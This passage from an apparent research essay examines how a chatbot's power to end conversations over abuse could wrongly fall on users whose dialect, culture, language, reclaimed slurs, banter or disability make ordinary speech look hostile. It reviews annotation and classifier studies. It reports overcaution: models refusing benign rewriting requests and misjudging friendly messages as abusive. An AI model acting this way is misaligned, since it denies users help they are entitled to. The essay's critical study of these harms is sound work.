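Majority voting works much less well when people's standards differ. Cercas Curry and colleagues kept every annotator's label, citing the criticism that a single "correct" label erases minority perspectives. Sap and colleagues also call majority votes inadequate for toxicity and suggest predicting the spread of opinion instead. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, LGBTQ+ people made up 16% of the sample. If panels of five were drawn at random from that sample, LGBTQ+ people would hold a majority on only about 3% of them, so they would nearly always be outvoted on questions where their experience led them to a different answer.

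When annotators label social media posts by majority vote, the outvoted minority often consists of people whom abuse targets, and the majority label leaves them underprotected. When a model decides whether to exit a conversation, the target is the model, so a majority vote may instead harm users, such as those whose ordinary banter sounds hostile to most annotators. The labels of dissenting annotators who recognise the banter would prevent a wrongful exit.

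Researchers can keep every reviewer's view even though the model must either end the conversation or let it continue. A developer can first estimate what share of reviewers would call a conversation abusive and then choose how large that share must be before the model may end it. Majority voting sets the threshold at just over half. If seven of ten reviewers call a conversation abusive, a majority rule would let the model end it, while a rule that required nine would not. A higher threshold fits an action that Anthropic describes as a last resort, but it also lets more real abuse continue.

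No agreement threshold can correct for a badly chosen panel, because ten reviewers who have never heard a particular style of teasing may all misread it in the same way.

Kumar and colleagues propose giving each person their own toxicity threshold. When the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, rated comments as 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the participants agreed. Adjusting the threshold for each individual improved accuracy by 86% on average, compared with 22% for adjusting it by demographic group. Personal thresholds make sense for a filter that hides comments from a reader, because readers can decide what they want to see. They don't work for exits, because the system could only adopt the user's threshold, and a cruel user would then set the standard for their own conduct.

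### What counts as a correct judgment

Kumar et al. and Sap et al. asked participants for their own opinions, and an honest opinion can't really be wrong. A reviewer applying Anthropic's rule, however, can make a mistake, even one that most people would make. If eight of ten reviewers called the novelist's torture scene abuse of Claude, those eight would have overlooked the exemption for dark creative themes, and an exit would still be wrongful.

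When the wording of the provider's rule settles a case, the correct judgment is the one that follows the rule, however reviewers vote. But rules leave gaps, and Sap and colleagues point out that annotators still disagree a great deal when researchers give them a definition of hate speech. Reviewers are likely to disagree about what counts as "needless" even if they have read the full transcript and know every exemption. The provider could have its own experts settle such cases, since they know best what the company intended. Users, however, know only the published words, and the DICES results suggest that specialists may be much stricter than ordinary readers.

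When measuring wrongful exits, it seems best to sort conversations into clear abuse, clear non-abuse and contested cases, and to report the contested ones separately. Forcing a verdict on those would make the error rate look more precise than it is. Anthropic limits exits to extreme cases, which gives the model some guidance when it decides whether to leave. If informed reviewers from varied backgrounds are evenly split over whether a conversation is cruel, it is hard to call it extreme, so the model should let it continue.

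## How culture and language change what offends

A message offends when it breaks a community's norms. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) similarly describes judgments of offence as moral judgments about where acceptable language ends under a given set of social norms. A chatbot that decides whether a user is abusive therefore has to apply some community's norms, and if the user grew up with different ones, it may mistake ordinary speech for hostility.

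### Norms that vary

Cultures and languages differ in how direct a polite request can be. "Send me the file" is a normal request in many languages, but many British people would find it curt and phrase it as a question. Forms of address can also offend. German speakers choose between a formal and an informal word for "you", and the informal one can insult a stranger. A model reading a German chat has to judge whether the user chose the informal word out of contempt or just because people talk casually to software.

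Swearing also varies by country. Sulpizio, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Taboo language across the globe*, asked 1,046 native speakers of 13 languages in 17 countries to write down every taboo word they could think of, then collected ratings of how offensive the words were. Sexual words and slurs ranked among the worst in most places. Sexual words, which include insults about the other person's mother, dominated the lists from East Asia, Chile, Spain, Serbia and Slovenia, while slurs were especially prominent in English-speaking countries and Central Europe. Blasphemies reached the top 20 only in Italy.

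An insult about someone's mother makes little literal sense when aimed at a chatbot. The user may have chosen the harshest insult in their language or a stock expression of annoyance, and a literal translation doesn't show which. Taboo words also aren't always insults. *Dutch taboo norms*, which covers 672 words, includes sexual terms such as "orgasm" that people rate as highly taboo but rarely use to insult anyone.

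Swearing can also strengthen bonds within a group and make people laugh, according to earlier research cited by Sulpizio and colleagues. When friends jokingly insult each other, how rude a word is depends on who says it to whom. If a user jokingly insults a chatbot as they would a friend, the model may judge the insult by the norms for strangers.

### Disagreement between and within countries

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate 4,554 English social media comments. They grouped the countries into eight regions, and at least three people from each region rated each comment on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive".

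Average scores differed between regions, and the difference was statistically significant for 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. With 0 as the lowest score, raters from Arab countries averaged 1.19 and those from Latin America 1.13, compared with 0.80 in both Oceania and the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries). But in their 2023 analysis of the same ratings, Davani and colleagues attributed 39.5% of the variance to differences between individuals, and only 2.9% to country and 0.7% to region.

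Agreement was poor even among people from the same region. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and from 0.09 to 0.11 across them, on a measure that, like alpha, corrects for chance. This is partly because Davani and colleagues chose half of the comments for being likely to divide people and another 40% for mentioning groups defined by religion, gender or sexual orientation. Ordinary messages would produce more agreement.

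Regional differences were smaller among the half of participants who received a definition of extremely offensive language, but they did not disappear. A clearer public definition of "cruel" or "needless" would probably reduce disputes about Anthropic's rule but not end them.

In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) compared hate speech labels from five English-speaking countries: Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their dataset, CREHate, contains 1,580 posts. Five people from each country labelled each post as hate speech or not, and the majority decided that country's label. The labels from all five countries matched for only 56.2% of the posts.

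That figure makes the cultural gap look larger than it is, because any five panels will sometimes disagree. Lee and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of panels that they drew at random from the annotators of all five countries:

| Panels compared | Posts with the same label |
|---|---|
| Australia and the United Kingdom, the closest pair | 83.7% |
| Two random mixed panels, on average | About 81% |
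| Two countries, on average | 78.8% |
| Singapore and South Africa, the most distant pair | 74.0% |

On average, panels from two different countries disagreed on about 21% of posts, and two panels of mixed nationality disagreed on about 19%, so most of the disagreement would remain even if nationality made no difference. This comparison slightly understates the effect of culture because the mixed panels contain people from several countries. For Singapore and South Africa, the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

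Agreement was also lower on posts that Lee and colleagues gathered using local terms from four of the countries (76.2%) than on posts from a mostly American dataset (80.5%). When they examined 400 disputed posts, sarcasm was the most common cause of disagreement, followed by personal bias on divisive topics and then swearing. Sarcasm and swearing are also typical of friendly insults to a chatbot.

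In both studies, different readers judged the same text. In an exit, the model judges text the user wrote, so the risk of a wrongful exit falls on users whose norms are more permissive than the model's. The Perspective API classifier matched majority opinion least well in the Sinosphere and Oceania, the two regions whose raters were least easily offended. If a chatbot were similarly strict, users there might face more wrongful exits. This is only an inference, because people who tolerate harsh comments don't necessarily write them.

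### Language models as judges across cultures

Lee and colleagues also asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, to label the posts. Its answers matched the US labels 80.6% of the time and the Singaporean labels 74.7% of the time. Noisier labels from Singapore don't fully explain the gap, because on posts where all five annotators from a country agreed, GPT-4 still matched the Americans 95% of the time and the Singaporeans 87%. Adding "in Singapore" to the question did not help. However, the researchers recruited annotators in the two countries through different platforms, which could account for some of the difference.

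Newer models may do better. In *Language, Culture, and Ideology*, Pihulski and Kocoń (2025) asked several models to judge political tweets from the viewpoints of different political personas in English, Polish and Russian contexts. Larger models that reason before answering were more consistent and more sensitive to cultural differences than smaller ones. But a more sensitive model isn't necessarily more accurate, because it can change its answer for a Polish persona without matching what Poles think.

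Other recent tests involve different judgments, so they are relevant to abuse only by analogy. For *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) recruited five people in each of 12 countries to judge whether an AI system in a short invented text showed faults such as stereotyping. The majority answer was the same in every country on only one of 11 questions, and on four questions it was yes in some countries and no in others. With panels of five, one person can change a country's majority, so some of these differences are probably noise. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models tested as a judge, matched the human majority 67.7% of the time. The models did best in countries where the annotators agreed most with one another.

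Disagreement among people does not fully explain where models perform poorly. *Toward Cultural Alignment (2026)* examines ratings of AI-made stories in five African communities. Agreement within the Luo and AmaXhosa groups of raters was similar and moderate, but GPT-5.5's scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the Luo ratings and only 0.28 with the AmaXhosa ratings. A provider that tested its model only with Luo speakers would have missed this problem.

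Models can judge text well across languages when the question is simpler than whether a user is abusive. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), model judges typically agreed with human annotators more than 85% of the time on whether a reply complied with a request or refused it, though they did worse in Igbo. Refusals tend to have recognisable wording, which makes them easier to identify than hostility.

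A model may also describe a norm correctly and still fail to apply it. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on more than 2,020 taboos from 77 countries and territories. In conversation, the models often failed to respect taboos that they could identify when asked directly. By analogy, a chatbot that can explain friendly insults might still classify one as abuse, so quizzing it about culture is a poor substitute for testing its abuse judgments.

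### Less common languages, mixed languages and blunt English

*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models (2026)* describes toxicity detection as less mature for languages with much less training text, for dialects, for messages that mix languages, and for harms specific to one culture. Less mature detection can miss real abuse as well as flag harmless messages, so this alone does not show that wrongful exits are more common in these cases.

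There is some evidence of false alarms. *Aya Model (2024)*, a paper on a multilingual language model, translated the same harmless English prompts into other languages and scored them for toxicity. Some languages consistently scored higher than others. The scoring system may have been biased against those languages, or the translations may have introduced offensive words.

Machine translation sometimes adds offensive words. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale (2022)* reports that toxic wording is concentrated in output that draws little on the source sentence, which suggests that the system generates some of it without any basis in the source. Translating an idiom literally can also make it seem offensive. An annoyed Spanish speaker may write "me cago en la leche", literally "I shit in the milk", a mild way to curse bad luck. The literal translation sounds disgusting and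 possibly hostile, although the phrase attacks nobody.

A current language model can usually read Spanish without translating it first, and it probably knows this idiom. Less common languages are harder, as are messages that switch language halfway through. Word lists do particularly badly on mixed text. For example, an English list can flag the German word "dick", which means "thick". A language model should avoid that mistake, but it may still misjudge tone when the grammar comes from one language and the swearing from another.

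The choice of model also affects results in multilingual settings. In *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, Ferrara (2026) used eight open models to label hate in Singaporean comments in English, Chinese and Malay. The best model was 95% accurate in a manual check, but agreement between models never exceeded a kappa of about 0.42. Ferrara concluded that the overall amount of hate was not well defined when models labelled it. In *From Ground Trust to Truth* (2025), different automated judgments of Korean political discussion overlapped by about 66%.

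Non-native writers also risk sounding ruder in English than they intend. In an invented example, a user writes, "You must correct this. I already told you. Why you do not understand?" Many native speakers would hear a reprimand, but the writer may simply have translated a normal request without knowing the softer phrasing. Redirection may not help, because the writer's English stays the same. D3CODE doesn't measure this risk, since Davani and colleagues recruited only people who reported a high level of English, and recruited them as readers rather than writers. The risk is plausible, but its size is unknown.

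*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models (2026)* reports that models similarly confuse a text's content with the user's purpose. Models refused some requests to rewrite hateful text in a harmless form, especially when the hatred concerned nationality, religion or political ideology. Translating the text significantly reduced these refusals while largely preserving its meaning. The language of a message can therefore affect how a model treats it, even when the content barely changes.

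### Arabic and Hebrew on Meta's platforms

Social media has a documented case of uneven enforcement between languages. During the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021, civil society groups complained that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was restricting Palestinian speech. Meta's Oversight Board recommended an independent review, which Meta commissioned from BSR, a sustainable business consultancy. *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022) presented the results.

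After adjusting for the number of speakers, BSR found that Meta wrongly removed posts and imposed penalties more often in Arabic than in Hebrew. In Hebrew, Meta more often failed to act against posts that broke its rules, though both kinds of error occurred in both languages. Wrongful removals also gave users "strikes" that could make their posts less visible, and these strikes remained for users who did not appeal.

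One cause was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. BSR thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. Meta may also have sent posts to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect. Meta trained the classifier on reviewers' decisions, so it probably reproduced their mistakes.

More real abuse stayed online in Hebrew because there was no classifier for it, while a poor Arabic classifier probably led to more wrongful removals. If Claude can end conversations in every language it reads, speakers of its weaker languages are in a position closer to that of Arabic speakers in 2021 than to that of Hebrew speakers, because Claude can still end their conversations even though it is worse at interpreting what they write.

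The comparison is limited because BSR had no data on how much content in each language actually broke the rules, so it could not establish the correct enforcement rates. Unlike Anthropic's rule against cruelty, Meta's policy on dangerous organisations also drew on US terrorism lists that focus disproportionately on Muslim groups, and this caused some of the difference.

BSR found no evidence of intentional bias at Meta, but it did find unintentional bias, in which neutral policies affected some groups differently. Rights organisations, however, called Meta's censorship of Palestinian voices "constant and deliberate" in a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022). BSR's account is more useful for thinking about exits because it explains how unequal treatment can arise without intent.

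In November 2024, Meta launched a system that sends Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. Meta (2025) expected this to reduce errors but gave no error rates. In the same final update, the company said it had fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations. It took no further action on a proposal to track how much hateful content targets particular groups.

### Whether cultures agree about extreme cruelty

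Anthropic limits its rule to extreme cases, so cultural differences over rudeness might matter little. People may all recognise an hour of deliberate torment as abuse even if they disagree about whether a swear word is offensive.

Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) provide the best support for this objection in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*. They surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries, in the main local languages, about 66 kinds of harmful content. Each person saw half the list and said how large a fine each post deserved and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. Respondents from different countries agreed most about the worst and the mildest harms, and least about those in between.

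Countries showed no such agreement about harassment, which is probably the category closest to abuse of a chatbot. It ranked as relatively severe in Turkey and relatively mild in Egypt. Countries disagreed even about some grave harms, and the highest and lowest rankings for the sexualisation of minors were 45 places apart. Jiang and colleagues did not ask about cruelty toward AI. People in every country might have ranked it near the bottom because they see no victim, but that agreement would not help a model to recognise extreme cruelty.

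The D3CODE ratings provide little evidence about extreme cases, because so many of the comments were deliberately chosen to be contested. CREHate includes severe hate speech, but its yes-or-no labels don't separate severe from mild. The taboo word lists cover extreme vocabulary and overlap considerably between countries. This supports the objection for words alone, though extreme words can still appear in friendly conversation.

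Even if cultures agree about extreme cruelty, a model may not recognise it equally well in each of them. GPT-4 was less accurate by Singaporean standards even on posts that were clear to local people, so limiting exits to clear cases would not necessarily have removed the gap. A current model may have a smaller gap, but it still has to tell cruelty from an unfamiliar style of joking. People in two countries can both condemn sustained cruelty and still disagree about whether an hour of joking insults counts as cruelty.

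## Bias against dialects, reclaimed words and disabled users

Misreadings also happen within a single country, where groups of speakers use the same words differently. Researchers have studied this most closely for African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans and some other people speak. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" simply means "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Perspective API classifier scored the AAE sentence 95% for toxicity and the other 6%.

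### How harmless text gets a high score

The error builds up in stages:

1. A dialect contains words that outsiders find offensive. AAE speakers use "ass" as part of a pronoun, as in the sentence above, or for emphasis, as in "a big-ass car".
2. Researchers often collect training messages by searching for offensive words, so the AAE messages they find contain more of these words than AAE normally does.
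3. Annotators who don't speak the dialect see the message without knowing who wrote it, and many label it offensive.
4. A classifier learns from those labels that the words predict offence, and so do other words that are common in the dialect.
5. The classifier then gives high scores to new messages in the dialect, including harmless ones.

The last stage spreads the mistake, because a few annotators' misreadings can affect every message that the classifier later scores.

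Sap and colleagues traced these stages in two collections of tweets that researchers often used to build hate speech classifiers. The first contains 24,783 tweets, which its creators found by searching for terms from an online database of hate speech. At least three paid annotators labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither, and 77% ended up in the "offensive" category. The second contains about 100,000 tweets, and five annotators labelled each as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

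Twitter accounts rarely state the author's race, so Sap and colleagues used the dialect of each tweet, estimated from its vocabulary, as an imperfect proxy. They used a statistical model that other researchers had built in 2016 from 60 million tweets with known locations and US census data on race and ethnicity. The model estimates how likely a tweet is to be in African American English (AAE) and how likely it is to be in "white-aligned" English.

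The more a tweet looked like African American English (AAE), the more likely annotators were to label it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the first collection) or abusive (0.35 in the second). Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and tested both on tweets held back from training. They also ran both classifiers on two other sets of tweets, one with estimated dialects and one whose writers had stated their race in a survey.

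| Measure | AAE or Black authors | White-aligned English or white authors |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets without the "offensive" label that the first classifier called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Tweets without the "abusive" label that the second classifier called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Average probability of "offensive" in new tweets, by estimated dialect | 38.7% | 18.5% |
| Average probability of "offensive" in new tweets, by stated race | 20.0% | 13.5% |

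The third row is the source of the often-repeated finding that AAE tweets are up to twice as likely to be labelled offensive. The gap by stated race is smaller, which would make sense if many Black authors often write in other varieties of English. Both comparisons assume that the two groups' tweets are equally toxic on average, an assumption Sap and colleagues acknowledge they did not test.

The first two rows are more striking because they show that the classifier was wrong even by the annotators' own labels. Its bias went well beyond theirs. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for AAE (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%), probably because annotators had called so many of the AAE tweets offensive that the classifier usually matched their labels by doing the same. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for AAE speakers.

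The problem extended beyond these two collections. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) examined classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets, and all five predicted abuse at substantially higher rates in AAE, according to Sabadin, Harding and Kingston's review in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

### Telling annotators the dialect

If annotators mislabel AAE because they don't recognise it, telling them about the dialect should help. Sap and colleagues tested this with 1,351 tweets and three separate groups of online workers, about three quarters of them white. One group saw only the tweet. The second also saw its likely dialect, and the third saw the author's likely race. Five workers in each group said whether each tweet was offensive to them, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. For the AAE tweets, the share of "yes" answers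 was:

| Information given | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced the ratings of offensiveness to anyone. Only information about race significantly changed what workers found offensive themselves.

The workers may not have understood the tweets any better. Their instructions also said that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and gave the suffix "-ass" as a harmless example, so some workers may simply have followed this hint. Sap and colleagues add that a wish not to seem prejudiced could have influenced the answers. This matters little for training data, since labels that follow a correct hint are still better. But the experiment doesn't show that a similar note in a chatbot's instructions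 would improve its abuse judgments.

### Dialect or swearing?

The main objection to this research is that dialect correlates with other features of tweets. If the AAE tweets in a collection contain more swearing or cover different topics, a classifier could score them higher even if dialect itself had no effect on the score. Some of Sap and colleagues' figures support this objection. Perspective's toxicity scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 to 0.45 in the two annotated collections, but at only 0.06 in a random sample of tweets.

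Sap and colleagues checked whether any single word explained their results. For each word in the vocabulary, they recalculated the correlations without the tweets containing it. Nearly all the correlations held. The exception was the correlation between AAE and the "hateful" label, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without two respelled forms of the N-word that are common in AAE. Because the check removes only one word at a time, it can't rule out that swearing as a whole explains the pattern.

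Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tested the effect of swearing more directly by rewriting tweets. They trained two newer classifiers on the same two collections and ran them on tweets very likely to be in AAE. They then replaced the swear words in roughly 6,000 of these tweets with milder words of similar meaning and ran the classifiers again.

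| Label | Original tweets | Swear words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (first collection) | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Abusive (second collection) | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hateful (second collection) | 27.9% | 5.5% |

In one case, the only change was from "ass" to "butt", and it turned an "offensive" tweet about a stranger into a "normal" one.

Swear words therefore cause a large part of the high scores, but it's hard to say how large. When Harris and colleagues checked 50 rewritten tweets by hand, only 78% had no swear words left and kept their meaning, so the effect of swearing may be bigger than the table suggests. The "offensive" label in the first collection covers any profanity, harmful or not, so a classifier that flags friendly swearing is applying that label correctly.

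Grammar seemed to matter much less. Harris and colleagues looked for four features of AAE grammar, including double negatives and the habitual "be" in "he be working out". The first classifier called 25% to 29% of the tweets with each feature offensive, compared with 28% of all the AAE tweets. But every tweet in this comparison was likely to be AAE. Harris and colleagues did not compare the same sentence in AAE and standard grammar, and they list that comparison as future work.

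Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, came closer to such a comparison, but tested language models instead of classifiers. They used software to rewrite the same statements in ten English dialects and produced versions in dialects of nine other language groups. Three small language models then rated the toxicity of each version. In English, the models' accuracy on the dialect versions differed from their accuracy on the standard version by only about 2 to 4 percentage points on average.

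This result fits the view that grammar alone has little effect, but the measure is weak. The models matched human ratings only about 49% of the time, and the comparison doesn't show whether their errors were too high or too low. A model that scored the dialect versions too high and the standard versions too low could be equally accurate on both and so look consistent. A matched-pair test would avoid this problem by changing only the dialect of a message and comparing the two judgments directly.

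The evidence on the whole supports the objection that much of what researchers called dialect bias is a reaction to particular words. The outcome for users is similar, because a chatbot that treats "ass" as hostile no matter who writes it will still mainly misjudge people for whom it is an ordinary word. But the remedy is different, since a model that could tell friendly swearing from hostile swearing would remove a good part of the gap without having to recognise any dialect.

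### Why debiasing fell short

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou et al., 2021) compared several methods for training the bias out of classifiers, using the second of Sap and colleagues' collections.

One method trains the classifier alongside a simple model whose only input is the tweet's dialect. The simple model learns whatever dialect alone can predict, which pushes the main classifier to learn from other features. The developers then discard the simple model. Another method keeps only the third of the training examples that are hardest for a classifier to label, because easy examples often contain misleading cues.

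Zhou and colleagues also tried correcting the labels. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, translate AAE tweets labeled toxic into white-aligned English. If a classifier labeled the translation harmless, they relabeled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. The researchers reviewed a sample of 50 changes and agreed with 84% on average.

| Method | Harmless AAE tweets wrongly flagged | Flagging rate for Black authors, compared with white authors |
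|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.8% | 1.74 times |
| Dialect-only model | 16.1% | 1.67 times |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 1.84 times |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 1.53 times |

Corrected labels worked best on both measures, though a sizeable gap remained. Training on the hardest examples reduced false alarms for African American English but slightly widened the gap between Black and white authors, so a developer who measured only dialect would have missed the wider racial gap.

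The debiasing methods fell short mainly because the labels were wrong. Even if a method stops a classifier from using dialect as a shortcut, the classifier is still trained to agree with annotators who misread the tweets. The test data contain the same mistakes, so a real improvement can look like a loss of accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues applied the first method to swear words instead of dialect, the false alarm rate on harmless tweets with swear words fell from 65% to 44%, while overall accuracy fell from 94% to 90%. Part of that lost accuracy may have come from the classifier no longer matching wrong labels.

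Zhou and colleagues warned against using their relabelling in real systems, because GPT-3 had probably seen few varieties of AAE in training. They recommended recruiting AAE speakers to label the data, which is slower and more expensive but addresses the mistake in the original labelling.

### From old classifiers to chatbots

Except for the three models that Faisal and colleagues tested, all the systems described so far are classifiers that score one message at a time, so their error rates are historical background rather than estimates for Claude.

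*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) is a recent study of an older kind of system. It tested toxic-bert, a freely available classifier, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English. Ghimire did not match the tweets for content and assumed that all of them were harmless, so differences in swearing or topic could explain some of the gap. The median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets accounts for most of the difference. The test does show that a biased classifier was still available to developers years after Sap and colleagues' study.

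Large language models learn from far more text than these classifiers did, but little of it is in AAE. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reviews research in which AAE made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because automated filters for quality and toxicity had removed it. The old classifiers' mistakes can therefore affect a chatbot by shaping the text it learns from. The paper also describes how reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, often gave mainstream white English higher scores than AAE.

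Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied what they called covert racism in language models. According to Haq and Saldías's summary, models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described African Americans positively when a prompt mentioned race openly, but made much more negative associations when only the dialect of a text hinted at race. A chatbot can therefore pass a test that asks about Black people and still judge a message more harshly because of its dialect. However, the study covered general judgments about a writer, not judgments of whether the writer was being abusive.

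The study closest to a chatbot judging a user's tone is *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025). It compared emotion labels from models and people on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of them rich in features of African American English (AAE). For the AAE-rich tweets, the study used only the labels of three African American annotators who spoke the dialect. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrongly detected anger in these tweets 2.8 times as often as in the others, and missed joy four times as often. SpanEmo, an older emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 60% of the AAE-rich tweets that contained none, compared with 25% of the others.

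Swearing again seems to be part of the explanation. The labels from the models and from the nine annotators who didn't speak AAE followed profanity more closely than the AAE speakers' labels did. Dorn and colleagues mention "You're a fool", which a user could easily say to a chatbot. White readers may take it as an insult, but it is often banter among African Americans.

This study is small, and most of the AAE-rich tweets had only two annotators. Using different annotators for the two kinds of tweet could also have distorted the comparison. But the AAE speakers generally noticed more anger than the other annotators, so their labels should have made false alarms about anger less common. The finding therefore looks fairly solid for GPT-4o-mini, although a stronger current model may do better.

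Haq and Saldías's own experiment is modest evidence that a few dialect features in a friendly request don't make a model less willing to help. They gave two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, the same tasks with different instructions, and reported that dialect almost eliminated refusals. Qwen never refused anything, so the result rests on Gemma. It also mostly reflects a comparison with prompts in which the user stated a race. Compared with plain standard English, the AAE wording made little difference. Gemma evaded the task 116 times with AAE and 95 times without it, out of about 2,200 prompts each. The AAE instruction was a single invented line that began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this" and contained no swearing, so the experiment shows little about how the model would interpret an annoyed user's messages.

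*When to Invoke* (2026) still describes language models' toxicity judgments as inconsistent across demographic groups, and proposes a correction that runs while the model judges. None of these experiments had a model judge whether a user was abusing it. They make it plausible that a current chatbot reads African American English as angrier than it is, but they can't show how often that would lead the chatbot to end a conversation.

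### Reclaimed slurs and identity words

Some groups have reclaimed slurs used against them, such as "queer", as signs of pride or closeness. Whether such a word is an insult depends largely on whether the writer belongs to the group, which a single message may not reveal.

Classifiers have handled reclaimed slurs worse than ordinary swearing. HateCheck, a set of test sentences from 2021, includes harmless uses of both, such as "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's a great fucking idea". Four systems, two of them commercial, correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but nearly all of those with swearing. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of harmless swearing but few reclaimed slurs. The good result for swearing is compatible with the false alarms that Zhou and colleagues found, because HateCheck tests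 for hate speech, a narrower category than toxic language.

*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes a more detailed test that included language models. The researchers took 109 tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and swapped eight slurs into each one. Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged 15.5% of the resulting posts harmful if a member of the group had written them, and 82.4% harmful if an outsider had.

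GPT-3.5 could not make this distinction. When the author belonged to the group, only 18% of the posts it flagged were harmful. That share fell to 5% for 464 posts whose wording made the author's membership clear, for example by using "us". A low share is expected when few posts are harmful, but the published figures also imply that GPT-3.5 flagged roughly six in ten of the harmless posts among these 464 posts.

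Telling the models who had written the post and giving them four worked examples with explanations helped somewhat. The share of flagged posts that were actually harmful rose from 18% to 31% for GPT-3.5 and from 19% to 40% for Meta's LLaMA 2. These error rates don't apply to queer speech in general, because the researchers picked tweets that an existing classifier had rated as highly toxic. Both models are also several generations behind current chatbots.

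The problem persists. A 2026 contest asked teams to build systems that detect reclaimed slurs in LGBTQ+ contexts, and *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes one entry. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, tested five open systems in eleven languages, including two current guard models (language models that screen messages for harm). They measured how well each system separated harmful messages from harmless ones with similar wording. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker.

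Words that merely name a group can also raise a toxicity score, because they often appear in abusive training examples. Ghimire gave toxic-bert two sentences about a man pointing a gun at a woman, which differed only in the man's religion. The sentence scored 0.68 when he was Christian and 0.90 when he was Muslim. With a threshold of 0.70, the classifier would flag only the sentence about the Muslim man.

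Reclaimed slurs and identity words may matter less for exits than these error rates suggest. Anthropic's rule concerns cruelty toward the model, and a user who calls themselves queer or describes their religion is not directing those words at the model. A capable chatbot should usually notice that. Mock insults are riskier because the user does direct them at the model. Sabadin and colleagues review research from 2021 in which a widely used toxicity service rated a significant number of prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The 2021 researchers attributed this to "mock impoliteness", a style of playful rudeness that helps people cope with hostility. When users direct this style at a chatbot, it poses the same problem as the friendly insults of the user who called Claude a "daft toaster".

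### Disabled users

The experiments on dialect and slurs did not compare disabled writers with others, so they give no false positive rate for disabled users. Bias against these users may still exist, and other studies may have examined it.

There is reason to expect errors, because some disabilities affect the features that an abuse judgment relies on. Some people with Tourette syndrome swear involuntarily, mostly in speech, so the swearing would reach a chatbot through a voice mode or dictation. Dictation software can also mishear people whose speech is unclear and insert a rude word. Some autistic people write bluntly, without the phrases that others use to soften a request. A brain injury can make anger harder to control, and memory problems can lead someone to repeat the same complaint many times, which may look like sustained hostility.

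The findings on AAE are most relevant to involuntary swearing because they show how strongly some systems react to swear words, whatever the user means. They are less relevant to bluntness or repetition, which may not involve offensive words.

A user could explain their disability at the start of a conversation, much as Dorn and colleagues told the models who had written each post. That information reduced false alarms in their experiment but left many in place, though a current model may respond to it better. The user would also have to disclose private medical information to get the treatment that others receive without asking. Involuntary swearing is not deliberate abuse, so it would be wrong for a model to end the conversation because of it, whether or not the user had explained it.

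## How consistent a model's own judgment is

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can end the conversation with one user and reply normally to another who wrote exactly the same thing. The judgment can also change when a developer rewords the model's instructions or replaces the model with another version.

### Consistency, accuracy and fairness

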